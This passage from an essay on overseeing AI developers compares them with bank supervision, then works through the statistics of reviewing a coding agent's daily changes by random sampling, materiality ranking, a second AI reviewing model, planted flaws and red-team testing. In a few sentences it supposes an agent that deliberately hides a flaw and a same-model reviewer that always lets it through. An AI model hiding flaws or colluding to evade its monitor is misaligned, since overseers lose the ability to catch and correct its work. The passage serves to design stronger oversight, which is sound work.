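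A state may learn more from employees than from the summaries. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that Illinois makes large developers set up an anonymous channel for warnings. An employee who uses it gets monthly updates, and officers and directors get a quarterly summary. A direct route to the board like this one might have helped at Silicon Valley Bank, where the full board may never have heard about the breached limits.

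New York seems the most likely of the three states to develop something like bank examiners. Its act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks. The office can make rules, and large developers pay its costs. The department has already begun to look at banks' use of AI-written code.

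Brundage and colleagues would rather leave most of the work to private auditors. They doubt that governments can hire enough specialists or keep up with the technology, and they do not want one institution to control all AI oversight. The government would set minimum standards and supervise the auditors, as it does for the firms that audit listed companies. The concern about hiring is serious, since the Federal Reserve struggled to find people who could review some of its own stress-test models. But private auditors cannot order a company to fix anything, so the company would still decide whether to act unless a regulator enforced the auditors' findings.

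### Too many changes to read

The coding agent's reviewers have a more basic problem than access or authority, which is that they read too few changes to find rare flaws quickly. Suppose that 2 of the agent's 2,000 changes each day contain a serious flaw, and that the reviewers read a random 5% of the changes, or 100 a day, and catch every flaw in them. Each flawed change has a 95% chance of being left out of the sample, so the reviewers miss both on about 90% of days (0.95 × 0.95) and find at least one on only about 10%. On average they will wait about ten days to find the first, and by then the agent will have made about 20 flawed changes.

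If each change takes 15 minutes to read, this already occupies three people full-time. To have a 90% chance of finding at least one flaw each day, they would have to read 68% of the changes, which would take more than 40 people. Reviewers also miss flaws, and if they miss half of those in the code they read, the 10% chance falls to about 5%. The agent's output can double next year while the number of reviewers stays the same.

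A bank might answer that the company is counting the wrong thing, since a validator tests a credit model as a whole and doesn't check every loan the model approves. This works because one bad loan costs the bank little, so what matters is how often the model is wrong. The same approach would work for most of the agent's changes, but a single change to the training software can spoil a model that takes months to train, so the company can't rely on a low average error rate.

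The company can, however, rank changes by materiality. If 100 of the 2,000 changes each day affect training software, monitoring or access rights, the same three people can read all of those instead of a random sample. If they still miss nothing, they will catch every flaw in the places where it could do the most damage. The company should base the ranking on which files a change touches, because the agent's description could be wrong. Some damaging flaws will still be in places ranked low. JPMorgan's wrong divisor was in an ordinary spreadsheet, which hardly anyone would have ranked as critical. A fourth reviewer could read about 28 of the other 1,900 changes at random. That would rarely catch a particular flaw, but over several months it might show whether the ranking leaves out anything important.

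A second AI model could read every change. Suppose it flags 80% of the flawed changes and mistakenly flags 3% of the sound ones. It would flag about 62 changes a day, which two people can read, and would catch at least one flaw on 96% of days. This is much better than random sampling and needs fewer people.

The 96% figure holds only if the reviewing model is equally good at finding every kind of flaw. If the coding agent runs on the same model, the reviewing model may overlook the mistakes the agent tends to make. If it flags only 20% of those, the chance of catching one on a given day falls to 36%, which is still more than three times the chance from reading at random. In the worst case, the agent hides a flaw deliberately and the reviewing model lets it through every time. People who read only the flagged changes would then never see the flaw, whereas the random sample would still give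 them a small chance of seeing it. Another company's model might be less likely to share the agent's faults, but using it could mean showing a competitor the code.

The company can measure how well the reviewing model catches flaws by planting some and removing them before they take effect. If people plant 50 over a month and the model flags 40, it probably catches between two-thirds and nine-tenths of flaws of that kind. This result is only weak evidence about kinds of flaw that nobody thought to plant. According to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk*, people usually can't list the dangerous scenarios for AI agents in advance.

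Brundage and colleagues recommend learning from penetration testing, in which a company pays people to break into its systems any way they can. Testers could spend a month trying to get a harmful change past both the reviewing model and the human reviewers. They would also work from their own ideas of what might go wrong, but unlike a fixed set of planted flaws, they could combine small weaknesses and try another approach when one failed.
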